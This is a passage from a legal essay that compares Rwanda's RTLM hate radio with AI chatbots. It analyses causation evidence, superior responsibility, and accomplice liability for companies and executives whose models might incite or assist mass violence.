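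A closer comparison is *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which the Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict against a Los Angeles radio station. The station had offered prizes to the first listeners to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another motorist off the road, and the man died. The court held that the station should have foreseen that young listeners would drive recklessly to win. If a station can be liable for a crash it never wanted, a station that called for a killing could hardly claim that the killing was unforeseeable. A claimant against RTLM would instead have had difficulty showing that the killing would not have happened without the broadcast. A claimant against an AI company would also have more trouble proving proximate cause, because a company that knows its model is sometimes misused may have had no reason to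 expect the particular massacre.

### How much violence the radio caused

Courts examine particular killings, whereas economists can compare places where people could hear RTLM with similar places where they could not. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) makes this comparison for Rwanda, where a village's reception depended partly on whether a hill stood between it and one of RTLM's two transmitters. Villages a few kilometres apart could therefore differ in reception for reasons unrelated to how much their inhabitants hated Tutsi.

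The study covers 1,065 villages. Software predicted the share of each village's area that had a usable signal, which averaged about 18 per cent. To measure violence, Yanagizawa-Drott counted the people whom the *gacaca*, community courts set up after the genocide, had prosecuted for violent crimes. About 77,000 of them belonged to a category that covered organisers, leaders and militia members, and about 433,000 were ordinary civilians. The comparison was between villages in the same commune, and it took account of altitude, distance to the transmitter and similar factors. In simplified form, the equation was

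log(people prosecuted) = β × (share of village covered) + other factors

The estimates of β for all violence ranged from 0.484 to 0.526, which means that full coverage increased the number of people prosecuted in a village by 62 to 69 per cent compared with no coverage (a factor of e^0.484 to e^0.526). Reception of the state station, Radio Rwanda, had no significant effect, which suggests that RTLM's content mattered rather than radio as such. But the margin of error was wide enough that the test could have missed a Radio Rwanda effect nearly as large as RTLM's.

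Militia violence also rose in villages whose neighbours within 10 kilometres had good reception, perhaps because militiamen who had heard the broadcasts recruited in the next village. In total, Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that RTLM was responsible for 50,715 of the 509,826 people prosecuted, or 9.9 per cent. The share was 29.0 per cent for militia violence and 6.5 per cent for violence by other civilians. The 50,715 figure is quite uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 21,000 people.

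The political scientist Scott Straus had already doubted that radio had such a large effect. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he compared four possible maps of the station's range with the dates on which killing began in about two-thirds of Rwanda's communes. None clearly matched. Killing started early in some areas that RTLM probably did not reach, and late in some that it did. The trial judgment listed only about ten cases in which an attack followed the broadcast of a name or place, and even 200 such cases would have been a small fraction of the genocide. Straus concluded that RTLM had a "marginal but real impact", mainly by strengthening local hardliners and triggering some attacks around Kigali. A 2019 version of his research, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?*, reached much the same conclusion five years after Yanagizawa-Drott's study appeared.

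The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Straus asked whether RTLM started the genocide and drew in most of the killers, and an estimate of 10 per cent would be consistent with answering no. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* adds that an average effect cannot disprove Straus's view that broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, criticizes the method more directly. Yanagizawa-Drott had data on reception but not on who listened. Similar studies in other countries checked signal strength against surveys of what people watched or heard. Only 104 of the 1,065 villages had a signal over at least half of their area, so the evidence on high coverage comes from relatively few places. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech group, also found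 that knowing a village's reception did not help the model predict violence in villages it had not been fitted to.

That result should lower confidence in the estimate, but it does not show that the effect was zero. When many other things influence violence, a real but modest effect can add little to a prediction. Random errors in measuring who listened would also tend to make the estimate too small. Danning's criticism does mean that the figure of 51,000 estimates the effect of radio coverage, and is much weaker evidence of how hearing the station affected a person.

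*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), by the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, compared how often anti-refugee posts appeared on the Facebook page of the AfD, a German far-right party, with attacks on refugees across German municipalities. When such posts were more common, attacks rose more in places where people used Facebook heavily. One measure of Facebook use was the number of local followers of Nutella's German page, which has no obvious connection with politics. The relationship weakened or disappeared during Facebook and internet outages, which is hard to explain if Facebook use was only a sign that a town was already hostile. But the data covered towns, not individual attackers, and the study did not separate the effect of Facebook's ranking system from that of having Facebook at all.

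### Thousands of perpetrators, but which ones?

Even if Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is exactly right, it may not help the family of a particular victim. Suppose that *N* people would have taken part in the violence without the radio, and that exposure raises participation by a fraction *x*. The number who take part is then *N*(1 + *x*), of whom *Nx* would not have done so otherwise. The share due to exposure is

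*Nx* / *N*(1 + *x*) = *x* / (1 + *x*)

This share is more than one half only when *x* is greater than 1, meaning that exposure more than doubles participation. In Yanagizawa-Drott's figures for full coverage, *x* is between 0.62 and 0.69, so the share is between 38 and 41 per cent. Suppose 1,000 people in a group of fully covered villages would have taken part without RTLM. With RTLM, using the lower figure, 1,620 do. The station is responsible for 620 of these perpetrators, but if a court knows nothing else about a particular one, he would probably have taken part anyway.

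The same is true of the country as a whole. RTLM may have led about 51,000 people to join in, but that is only about one in ten of the half-million perpetrators. If killings were spread evenly among all the perpetrators, any given killing would probably not have been due to the station. Some American courts apply this reasoning to drugs and chemicals. In 1995 a federal appeals court rejected claims that Bendectin had caused birth defects, partly because the families' experts could not show that it had more than doubled the risk.

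The formula gives a minimum because it assumes that the broadcasts deterred no one. If they drew 700 people in and kept 80 out, the net increase would still be 620, but 700 of the 1,620 participants would have taken part because of the radio.

It also treats everyone in a covered village alike, whether or not they listened. In the 1991 census, about 34 per cent of households in the sample owned a radio. If RTLM affected only those households, the 62 per cent increase for the whole village would mean an increase of about 180 per cent among listeners, and the share due to the radio among them would be about 65 per cent. That is probably too high, since people listened together and repeated what they heard, but the estimated share depends heavily on who was listening.

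Militias are another exception. The estimates that include neighbouring villages put *x* at about 3.6 for militia violence in a fully covered village whose neighbours had half coverage, which would mean that nearly four in five militia members there owed their participation to RTLM. Few places had such good reception, and the estimate for neighbouring villages is imprecise, so this is weak evidence about any one man. Still, the claim that no killing passes the halfway mark holds for the averages but may not hold for every group.

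The study's biggest omission is how victims were chosen, because it counted only perpetrators. RTLM may not have drawn any more men to the roadblock where Désiré Nsunguyinka died, but it gave the guards already there the licence number of the car to stop. A statistical study would count this as no effect, while a court could reasonably find that he would have got through without the broadcast.

### What the logs of an AI system could prove

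The evidence before the ICTR did not show whether the men who killed Shamukiga and Kabaka had been listening to RTLM. An AI system can keep much better records. A chatbot's logs may show which account received which words, at what minute, and what the user wrote in reply. A platform can record that a post stayed on a user's screen for 40 seconds and that the user then shared it. If investigators can connect the account to a killer, they can show exposure and measure the time between the message and the attack, the two points on which the ICTR prosecution failed.

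The records would still not show what the killer would have done without the chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot where members of a minority live may have decided to attack them before he opened it. His earlier messages might help the defence by showing that the model added nothing to his plans. People also share phones, and a killer who never used the service may have acted on what a neighbour read out to him.

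Exposure online is also less random than radio reception in Rwanda's hills. A ranking system shows violent posts to the people it predicts will react to them, and some of those people may already be more inclined to violence. If they then attack more often than other users, the cause may be the system's influence or that existing inclination. The best evidence would come from experiments in which a platform shows different versions of its feed to randomly chosen groups of users. Companies routinely run such experiments to measure clicks. In principle, investigators could match the groups to police records and estimate *x* directly, although attacks are so rare that only very large groups would give a clear answer.

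A deployer may also delete its logs after a few weeks or never keep any, and the developer of an open-weight model has no logs from copies that other people run.

### The three scenarios

In scenario A, the messages to individual men could support a charge of instigation if the logs show that a recipient read one and soon afterwards attacked the neighbours it described. The militia leader cannot be linked this way to killers who never saw a message, unless a recipient passed it on or recruited them. A civil claim against the chatbot company would be weaker, because the leader might have persuaded the same men with a cruder message he wrote himself. Scenario B offers the strongest causal evidence if the service told a listener where to find a family and he went there within hours, much like the broadcast of Nsunguyinka's licence number. Advice to attack the minority, given weeks earlier to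 someone already in a militia, would be more like the early broadcasts about Shamukiga. The original developer could argue that the broadcaster would have downloaded another open-weight model instead, which is a serious answer under the but-for test if a comparable model was available. In scenario C, a court can convict the supporters of incitement without proof of effect. A claimant suing the platform, however, must compare what happened with what would have happened under a different ranking system, because some users would have seen the posts anyway. If the ranking system raised participation in the attacks by 60 per cent, three in every eight attackers would not have taken part without it, but a family relying on that figure alone would lose under the more-likely-than-not standard.

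## Control: when owners, editors and executives answer for a medium

The Rwanda tribunal sent Ferdinand Nahimana to prison for what other people said on RTLM, relying on the doctrine of superior responsibility. The presenters had to intend the destruction of the Tutsi, but the judges could convict Nahimana of incitement without proof that he shared that intent, if he had reason to know what the presenters were doing and did nothing about it. Under the same doctrine, a prosecutor would not have to prove that an AI company executive had genocidal intent.

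### The three elements

The prosecution has to prove that the defendant was the superior of the person who committed the crime and had effective control over him. It must also prove that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that the subordinate was about to commit the crime or had done so, and that the defendant failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish the subordinate.

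To decide whether Nahimana was a superior, the appeals judges in the Media Case asked only whether he had the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. They rejected his argument that a civilian in a private company must have powers like those of a public authority. A job title or a legal power can help prove that ability, but a title is neither necessary nor sufficient. A seat on a board of directors can prove control only together with other evidence.

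A superior has "reason to know" if he has general information that warns him of possible crimes, even if he did not hear the broadcast. But the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held in the Čelebići case in 2001 that he is not liable merely for failing to look for such information.

The subordinate's crime can be incitement itself, so the prosecution need not prove that the subordinate killed anyone. Because incitement is complete as soon as the words go out, a superior may learn of it too late to prevent it. The superior must then punish the speaker, for example by dismissing them or reporting them to the authorities.

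### Nahimana and the peacekeepers

Phocas Habimana was RTLM's director on paper. But in August 1993 the editor-in-chief, Gaspard Gahigi, called Nahimana "the top man" at the station, and in February 1994 Nahimana introduced himself as its director at a meeting in the Ministry of Information. He could sign the company's cheques and chaired the committee that oversaw programming. When the ministry complained about broadcasts, he defended the station and promised to correct the journalists' mistakes. The judges concluded from this that he had effective control until at least 6 April.

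The evidence for the following weeks was weaker. Nahimana said the army had taken over the station, but the judges did not believe the two RTLM presenters whose evidence he relied on, Valérie Bemeriki and Georges Ruggiu. The prosecution relied mainly on one episode. In late June or early July 1994, the French ambassador Yannick Gérard told Nahimana that RTLM had to stop its verbal attacks on the UN peacekeepers and their commander, General Roméo Dallaire. Nahimana promised to speak to the journalists, and the attacks stopped within two days. The judges took this as proof that he could still intervene.

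The historian Alison Des Forges, an expert witness, gave this account, which she had heard years later from a diplomat who was at the meeting. In the same appeal, the judges refused to rely on another expert's hearsay about the deaths of a man's children. But Nahimana's lawyers had not objected at the trial to Des Forges's account of the meeting, and the diplomat had a telegram recording the exchange.

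The inference is open to doubt even if the story is true. Presenters who would stop insulting a Canadian general to please France might have refused to stop calling for the killing of Tutsi, by then the station's main activity. A success in late June is also weak evidence of what Nahimana could have done in April. The judges answered that he had been in control before 6 April and that nothing reliable showed he had lost it. If he had ordered the presenters to stop and they had ignored him, he would have had a much better defence.

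His knowledge was easier to prove. The judges thought that a letter in October 1993, or at the latest a ministry meeting that November, had put him on notice, and he admitted hearing broadcasts after 6 April that called for violence against Tutsi. He said that intervening would have risked his own life and his family's, but the judges thought that his post as adviser to Rwanda's interim president protected him. He also argued that RTLM's president, the businessman Félicien Kabuga, was in the country and could have acted, but a superior has to use his power even if others share it.

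### The number two and the editor

Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza had also controlled RTLM before 6 April. For the later period, the judges had evidence of a conversation in Geneva in June, when he and Nahimana told the Swiss journalist Philippe Dahinden that the station was about to move, and of a joke Barayagwiza made about competition from a radio station Dahinden was planning. This showed that Barayagwiza was still in touch with RTLM, but not that he could give orders there. Nahimana's success in protecting the peacekeepers did not prove that Barayagwiza, his deputy, could have done the same.

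Barayagwiza's earlier control did not help the prosecution, because it had not proved that any broadcast from that period incited genocide.

He also led the CDR, the Hutu extremist party. The ICTR's appeals judges had no doubt that he had substantial influence over its members and militia, but this did not prove he could prevent or punish all their crimes. The trial judges had pointed out that a party's members, unlike a company's employees, do not work for it. They gave Alfred Musema, who ran a tea factory, as an example of a civilian superior.

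The judges treated everything in *Kangura* as the publication of its editor, Hassan Ngeze, including an inciting article signed only "Kangura", so his conviction as editor did not depend on superior responsibility. A former employee had testified that Ngeze was "the boss" and had the last word in editorial meetings. An editor who approves an article for print adopts it as his own statement. Nobody at a chatbot company approves an answer before the user reads it, so a prosecutor could not normally use this reasoning against its managers. A radio station that chose chatbot answers to read on air would be in much the same position as Ngeze.

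### How the Kabuga case ended

A trial of Félicien Kabuga could have shown what a medium's founder and financier is liable for. Prosecutors alleged that he was president of RTLM's steering committee and ran the station with others in a way that spread hatred of Tutsi, according to *Termination of Proceedings in the Case Against Félicien Kabuga* (2026) from the IRMCT, the court that took over the Rwanda tribunal's cases. They also alleged that he raised money to buy weapons for the Interahamwe militia. The tribunal first indicted him in November 1997, but he stayed in hiding until French police arrested him on 16 May 2020.

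Kabuga's trial began in September 2022, and by March 2023 the judges had heard 24 prosecution witnesses. But Kabuga had dementia, according to PBS's *Rwandan genocide suspect dies in custody in The Hague* (2026), and in June the judges declared him unfit to stand trial. A majority wanted to keep hearing evidence without the possibility of a conviction. The appeals judges ruled in August that the court had no power to do this and ordered an indefinite stay.

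Kabuga remained in custody because European countries were reluctant to accept him and the judges found him too ill to fly to Rwanda. He died in the prison hospital in The Hague on 16 May 2026, exactly six years after his arrest. The judges closed the case four days later.

No court ever decided whether he was guilty, so the case left no verdict that a court could apply to the chairman or main investor of an AI company. It can still show what prosecutors think the law allows. In IRMCT's *Second Amended Indictment* (2021), they charged the incitement under Article 6(1), so they would have had to prove his own part in the crime rather than a failure to restrain the presenters.

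### The stricter rule in The Hague

Article 28 of the Rome Statute has one rule for military commanders and another for other superiors. A company executive would normally come under the second, which is harder to satisfy than the rule the judges applied to Nahimana.

| | Rwanda tribunal | ICC: military commander | ICC: civilian superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required knowledge | Knew, or had general information that warned of possible crimes | Knew, or should have known in the circumstances | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |
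| Which crimes of subordinates count | Any crime in the tribunal's statute | Any crime within the ICC's jurisdiction | Only crimes connected with activities that the superior was responsible for and controlled |
| Must poor control have led to the crime? | No | Yes | Yes |

The limit on activities means a station manager could answer for a presenter's broadcasts but not for a murder the presenter committed at home. ICC judges have disagreed about how close the link between poor control and the crime must be.

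The difference in how much knowledge the two rules require could decide a case about a chatbot. Suppose an executive reads in a weekly report that users in one country have complained about "hostile ethnic content". Under the Rwandan rule, the report might be enough to warn her of possible crimes. Under the Rome Statute, she could argue that it did not clearly indicate that anyone was committing a crime. That defence would be much weaker if a journalist had sent her a translated conversation in which the chatbot called for the killing of a minority, and she had ignored it. Nahimana's knowledge would probably have met the Rome Statute's stricter test too, at least after he heard the calls for violence himself.

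Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to "crimes within the jurisdiction of the Court". The Statute lists incitement as a way of taking part in a crime rather than as a separate crime, so a defence lawyer could argue that a superior is not liable for a presenter who only incited. If the argument succeeded, the ICC could not convict someone in Nahimana's position, as a superior, for a subordinate's incitement.

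The superior also needs to take only reasonable measures. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, as the commander of troops who had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. Its appeals judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. They held that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and that the trial judges had not sufficiently considered how hard it was to investigate troops in another country.

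Under that approach, a company would probably not have to shut down a chatbot with millions of users because of one inciting answer. It could block answers on the conflict or suspend the service in one language while it looked for the fault. If the calls to kill continued, shutting down the whole service would become a reasonable measure.

### Hosted models and published models

Effective control is easier to apply to a hosted model, which runs on the company's own computers. The company can change the standing instructions, add filters, close a user's account or switch the service off. It can also monitor conversations if it keeps them. In July 2025, xAI deleted Grok's posts about Hitler and restricted the chatbot to images, so it could hardly claim that it had no means of silencing Grok. Nahimana similarly could not explain away his intervention for the peacekeepers. xAI's control was firmer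 than his in one respect, because a presenter may refuse an order, whereas a hosted chatbot cannot answer anyone once the company shuts down the computers running it.

A court would still have to identify the individuals who had this control. An executive who can order a shutdown has it. A safety manager who can only recommend a shutdown probably does not, and neither does a board member who sees a quarterly summary, unless there is other evidence that staff follow that person's instructions.

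The developer of an open-weight model has complete control until it publishes the parameters and almost none afterwards. It can remove the files from its own website and release a safer version, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. A licence that forbids calls to violence may give it a right to sue, but not the material ability to stop the output, which may come from a computer the developer does not know exists. Like Barayagwiza, the developer had control before there was a crime to prevent.

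Superior responsibility concerns how a person uses the power they have when the crime takes place. The developer of a hosted model can therefore face questions that the developer of a published one avoids, which seems to reward a company for giving up control. If publishing the model was itself wrongful, a prosecutor would need another basis for liability, such as aiding and abetting.

### The missing subordinate

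Controlling a chatbot does not make its operator a superior in the legal sense, because superior responsibility requires a subordinate who commits a crime. A model cannot commit incitement as RTLM's presenters could, because it has no intent that the law recognises, even if its answers closely resemble Kantano Habimana's broadcasts.

Courts have refused to hold a commander liable for a subordinate's crime without a finding that the subordinate committed one. Naser Orić commanded Bosnian forces at Srebrenica early in the Bosnian war, and the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted him in 2006 over the murder and cruel treatment of Serb detainees. The appeals judges acquitted him in 2008, partly because the trial judges had identified only one culpable subordinate and had never established that he was criminally responsible.

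If an employee of an AI company deliberately trained a chatbot to call for genocide, or wrote standing instructions telling it to, because he wanted the targeted group destroyed, and his manager found out and did nothing, the manager could be liable without sharing the employee's aim. The manager would not be liable on this basis if the employees were only careless or indifferent, because no subordinate would have committed incitement. This is so even if the manager has complete control over the chatbot and knows exactly what it is telling people.

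A developer can usually cut off a deployer that uses its hosted model, and a deployer can close a user's account, but this power does not make the customer a subordinate, just as an electricity company's power to disconnect a radio station does not make the station's presenters its subordinates. The appeals judges in the Media Case did not require a direct, individual relationship between superior and subordinate, but they did require more than influence. A commercial contract normally gives the supplier no authority over what the customer's staff do.

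### "Digital subordinates"

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Their main example is Lavender and Gospel, two systems that the Israeli army used in Gaza to help select targets. Officers made the final decision, but Scharf and Bazzy argue that this kind of human control can be an illusion. People under pressure tend to accept a machine's recommendation, and much of the real control lies with those who designed or tested the system.

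They would therefore hold commanders responsible for AI systems under their control, even highly autonomous ones. They would count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, along with a longer chain of decision-makers. They want judges to adapt existing law to do this, and they prefer this approach to strict liability, which Mia Swart and others have supported. They also propose the term "digital co-perpetrators" for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely.

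If the proposal were applied to a chatbot, the model would take the presenter's place. Prosecutors would have to show that a manager could control the chatbot, knew or had reason to know that it was producing calls for genocide, and failed to stop it. This would cover a manager who reads the logs during a massacre and leaves the service running to keep its audience. The rule is better than strict liability, which would also punish an innocent manager who had no warning.

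The long list of possible commanders is much less convincing as a description of who commands what. A procurement officer who bought a system two years ago may have no access to it now. A developer may have sold the system to an army that runs it on its own machines. Calling these people commanders would make little sense under the effective control test, under which Barayagwiza was acquitted over RTLM's later broadcasts, unless they could still change the system or shut it down. If courts kept that test, the list would become much shorter in most cases.

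A deeper objection is that the rule assumes human wrongdoing. Scharf and Bazzy themselves cite the legal scholar Guido Acquaviva, who notes that Article 28 is written for human subordinates and may leave a gap when a machine acts. The duty to punish, for example, is hard to apply to a model. A commander punishes a soldier partly to warn the others, but retraining a model is a repair, and the model has done nothing that deserves punishment.

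Holding a superior responsible for what an AI system does is even harder when the crime is incitement. If a targeting system recommends an attack on a shelter and an officer approves it, a court can ask whether the officer committed a war crime. But incitement to genocide requires an inciter with genocidal intent. A court can convict a superior who lacks that intent because a subordinate had it. If the subordinate is a chatbot, the manager could be guilty of incitement to genocide even though no human in the chain intended genocide.

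Courts have already extended a rule made for generals to the head of a tea factory and the founder of a radio station, and a supporter of this proposal could cite those cases. The reason for the rule, that people should use their power to stop grave crimes, also seems to apply to someone who can turn off a chatbot. But those cases only widened who could count as a superior. The subordinates were still people who had committed crimes, whereas under this proposal there would be no guilty subordinate. The ICC would probably have to reject it, since its Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly. A legislature could punish the same manager more honestly by creating a separate offence of knowingly leaving a service running while it puts out calls for mass killing, with a penalty that reflects what he did.

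### Trying the company itself

Finding one guilty executive would matter less if a court could convict the company. The ICC cannot, because Article 25(1) of its Statute covers only "natural persons". France's attempt to include companies in 1998 ran into a problem with the rule that the ICC acts only when a country is unwilling or unable to prosecute. A country whose law did not recognise corporate crime would always have been unable to prosecute a company.

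One international court has convicted a media company. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which investigated the 2005 assassination of the former prime minister Rafik Hariri, decided in 2014 that it could punish companies for contempt. In 2016 it convicted the publisher of the Lebanese newspaper *Al-Akhbar* for revealing information about supposed secret witnesses and fined it 6,000 euros. The case shows that an international court can try a company, but contempt is a minor offence and does not require the kind of intent that incitement does.

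Several countries hold companies criminally liable. American federal prosecutors can charge a company with a crime that an employee committed in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Dutch law allows prosecutors to charge companies with crimes in general. In France, a company can answer for crimes that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. In January 2024, France's highest court upheld a charge of complicity in crimes against humanity against the cement company Lafarge, over payments made to armed groups, including Islamic State, to keep its factory in Syria running. Germany has no corporate criminal liability and imposes administrative fines on companies instead.

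These laws still require a guilty mind, and in the American and French systems a prosecutor normally has to prove that a person whose conduct counts as the company's had one. For most federal crimes in Australia, a prosecutor can instead prove a company's fault by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. A company that repeatedly ignored warnings about a chatbot and rewarded staff only for keeping users engaged might have such a culture. It is much more doubtful that a culture of indifference could ever amount to an intent to destroy a group.

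The African Union's Malabo Protocol of 2014 has perhaps the most suitable wording for large companies. It would give a planned African criminal court jurisdiction over them, treat a company as knowing a fact even if the information was divided among its employees, and allow judges to infer the company's intention from its policy. The Protocol has not taken effect because too few governments have ratified it.

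### Who is whose superior in the scenarios

In scenario A, the militia leader is the superior of any recipients who belong to his militia, so he could answer for their killings even if the prosecution failed to prove that his messages prompted them. The chatbot company could have closed his account, but he was its customer rather than its subordinate, and it did not know about him. Scenario B is the closest to Nahimana's case, because the managers can read the logs and shut the service down within minutes. They could be liable as superiors if a technician, intending genocide, built the service to call for it, and the managers knew this or, at the ICC, consciously disregarded clear information about it. If no technician had genocidal intent, no subordinate committed the crime, and the managers could escape this form of liability however many warnings they ignored. Scharf and Bazzy's proposal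 would be aimed at these managers, but it should not reach the original developer, which lost control of the model when it published the parameters. In scenario C, the platform can remove the supporters' posts and change the ranking system at any time, but this control over what people see does not give it authority over the supporters. Its engineers are its subordinates, but they did not commit incitement. The leaders of the armed movement could be the supporters' superiors if they could actually discipline them, but as Barayagwiza's case shows, being admired and usually obeyed would not be enough.

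## Assistance: when supplying the means is complicity

A company that sells access to a language model has customers rather than subordinates, so superior responsibility will rarely apply to its managers. They could still be accomplices. Aiding and abetting means knowingly giving help that has a substantial effect on another person's crime, and the helper needs no authority over the criminal. Prosecutors have used it against arms suppliers and chemical dealers. Whether an AI supplier would be liable depends mostly on what it knew about a particular customer and on whether the court requires more than knowledge.

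### The crime, the help and the knowledge

A person can be liable for assistance only if there is a crime to assist. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, points out that if a fully autonomous system did everything itself, there would be no crime. This matters less in a massacre, where people do the killing. If a chatbot tells a man where to find a family and he murders them, he has committed a crime, and someone who supplied the chatbot may have aided it even if nobody committed incitement.

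As with instigation, assistance can count even if the crime would have happened without it. The helper and the criminal need not have agreed on anything, and the help can be remote in time and place, so distance alone does not protect a developer on another continent. A supplier can still argue that the effect was slight. That argument is strong if its chatbot only polished one leaflet, but weaker if it wrote several thousand letters for a man with no staff, who probably could not have written them himself.

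Most international case law also requires the helper to know that he is assisting a crime and to know its essential elements. For genocide, he must know that the killers intend to destroy the group, but he need not share that intent. In 2004, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges applied this rule to Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general who had let his superiors use his corps's men and resources for the Srebrenica massacre. They found that he knew of the genocidal intent but did not share it, and convicted him of aiding and abetting genocide.

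Knowledge is a much lower requirement than the purpose needed for incitement, but prosecutors may still fail to prove it. The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's Iraq a chemical that the regime turned into mustard gas and used on Kurds. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew of the regime's genocidal intent.

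### The men who sold Zyklon B

The Hamburg firm Tesch & Stabenow sold the pesticide Zyklon B for killing lice and other vermin, and the camp at Auschwitz was among its customers. The SS used much of the gas there to fumigate clothing and barracks, and the rest to murder prisoners.

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, the owner of a firm accused of supplying Zyklon B to the SS, along with his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said the prosecution had to prove that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for. He did not list any requirement to prove that the accused wanted anyone to die.

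Tesch denied knowing that the gas was used to kill people. But a former bookkeeper testified to having read a travel report in which Tesch recorded advising officers to kill Jews with gas, much as the firm killed vermin. The report was never found. Another employee remembered Tesch saying in 1942 that the authorities were using the gas on people. No document or conversation directly showed that Weinbacher knew, but he ran the firm during Tesch's long absences and had access to the same reports. The court convicted both men, and the British hanged them in May 1946. It acquitted Drosihn because he had no power to influence or stop the deliveries.

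The court gave no reasons, so lawyers who cite the case are relying on the judge advocate's advice. A trial two years later shows how important the employees' testimony was. Three directors of the chemical group IG Farben had sat on the supervisory board of Degesch, the company behind Zyklon B. American judges acquitted them of this charge in 1948 because neither the volume of production nor large shipments to concentration camps proved that they knew about the murders.

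An AI company has people in all these positions. An executive who learns what a customer is doing and renews the contract resembles Tesch. An engineer who learns the same thing but cannot close the account is closer to Drosihn. A director who knows only that sales in a war zone have tripled is much like the men from IG Farben.

### The dispute over specific direction

Momčilo Perišić was the Yugoslav army's chief of staff from 1993 to 1998 and sent weapons and officers to the Bosnian Serb army, which was fighting a war and committing atrocities. The Yugoslavia tribunal sentenced him to 27 years in 2011. Its appeals judges acquitted him in February 2013, holding that help must be "specifically directed" at the crimes. They said the prosecution must prove such direction explicitly when the helper is far from the scene. They thought the evidence was consistent with help for the general war effort,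 even if Perišić knew about the crimes.

Seven months after Perišić's acquittal, the appeals judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone refused to follow its reasoning. Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia, had supplied arms to rebels in Sierra Leone who murdered, raped and mutilated civilians. The judges found that customary international law does not require aid to be specifically directed at the crimes, and they upheld Taylor's sentence of 50 years. In January 2014 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges also rejected the requirement, in the case of Nikola Šainović and other Serbian officials convicted over crimes in Kosovo. Prosecutors then tried to reopen Perišić's acquittal, but the judges refused.

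The requirement had a sensible aim, since governments often arm allies whose soldiers commit some crimes. But it lets a supplier knowingly keep supplying a customer who commits atrocities, as long as the customer also does something lawful. Under it, Tesch could have argued that his gas was for killing lice. The later judgments are more persuasive, and a court applying customary law today would probably require only knowledge and a substantial effect on the crime.

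### The purpose test in The Hague

Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers anyone who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and expressly includes providing the means. A supplier who wants only to be paid can argue that he lacked that purpose. Tesch might have escaped conviction under this wording unless the judges inferred that purpose from his continued deliveries. Coco adds that the helper does not have to share the killers' intent, so in a genocide case he must mean to help but only has to know that they want to destroy the group.

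Prosecutors could also use Article 25(3)(d), which covers intentional contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose. The contributor need only know that the group intends to commit the crime. ICC judges used the provision in 2014 to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who had helped supply weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. Coco thinks it could also apply to a technology supplier who provides or maintains an AI system for a client despite knowing of the client's criminal plans. Because the provision requires a group, it would not apply to someone who supplied a lone killer. The ICC has also tended to demand near certainty when assessing what a defendant knew.

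### Twitter v. Taamneh

An Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on 1 January 2017. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American anti-terrorism statute. The statute allows American victims to claim damages from anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family argued that the companies had known for years that Islamic State recruited and raised money on their services, and had done too little to remove the group.

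The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in May 2023. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) summarises the test as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies gave Islamic State the same service they offered almost anyone, and the judges regarded the recommendation algorithms as part of that service. The family did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. It complained mostly that the companies had failed to act, but the Court knew of no general duty to cut off customers known to be misusing a service. The Court also feared that a looser test could make "ordinary merchants" liable for any misuse of their goods, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*.

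The decision does not protect every supplier. The Court said the result might differ if a company provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold goods so dangerous that an attack was foreseeable. It cited a 1943 case in which a drug company mailed a small-town doctor far more morphine than any practice could need. The Court weighed the help and the guilty knowledge together, so very direct help can make up for weaker evidence of knowledge, and vice versa.

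An AI company that sells the same chatbot to everyone could rely on *Taamneh*. But it would find it harder to call itself passive, because its model writes each message at a user's request.

### What Cisco v. Doe leaves

Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese religious movement, sued the American networking company Cisco, alleging that it had designed much of the "Golden Shield", a surveillance system built for the Chinese authorities, who used it to find, arrest and torture them. According to their complaint, Cisco advertised the system's use against Falun Gong in its marketing materials and called the movement's members "viruses" in internal files. Engineers in California allegedly continued to support and upgrade the system.

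The plaintiffs in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023) relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over breaches of international law. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed these claims to proceed. Judge Christen would have dismissed them because they concerned China's treatment of its own nationals, but still called the majority's analysis of aiding and abetting careful and cogent.

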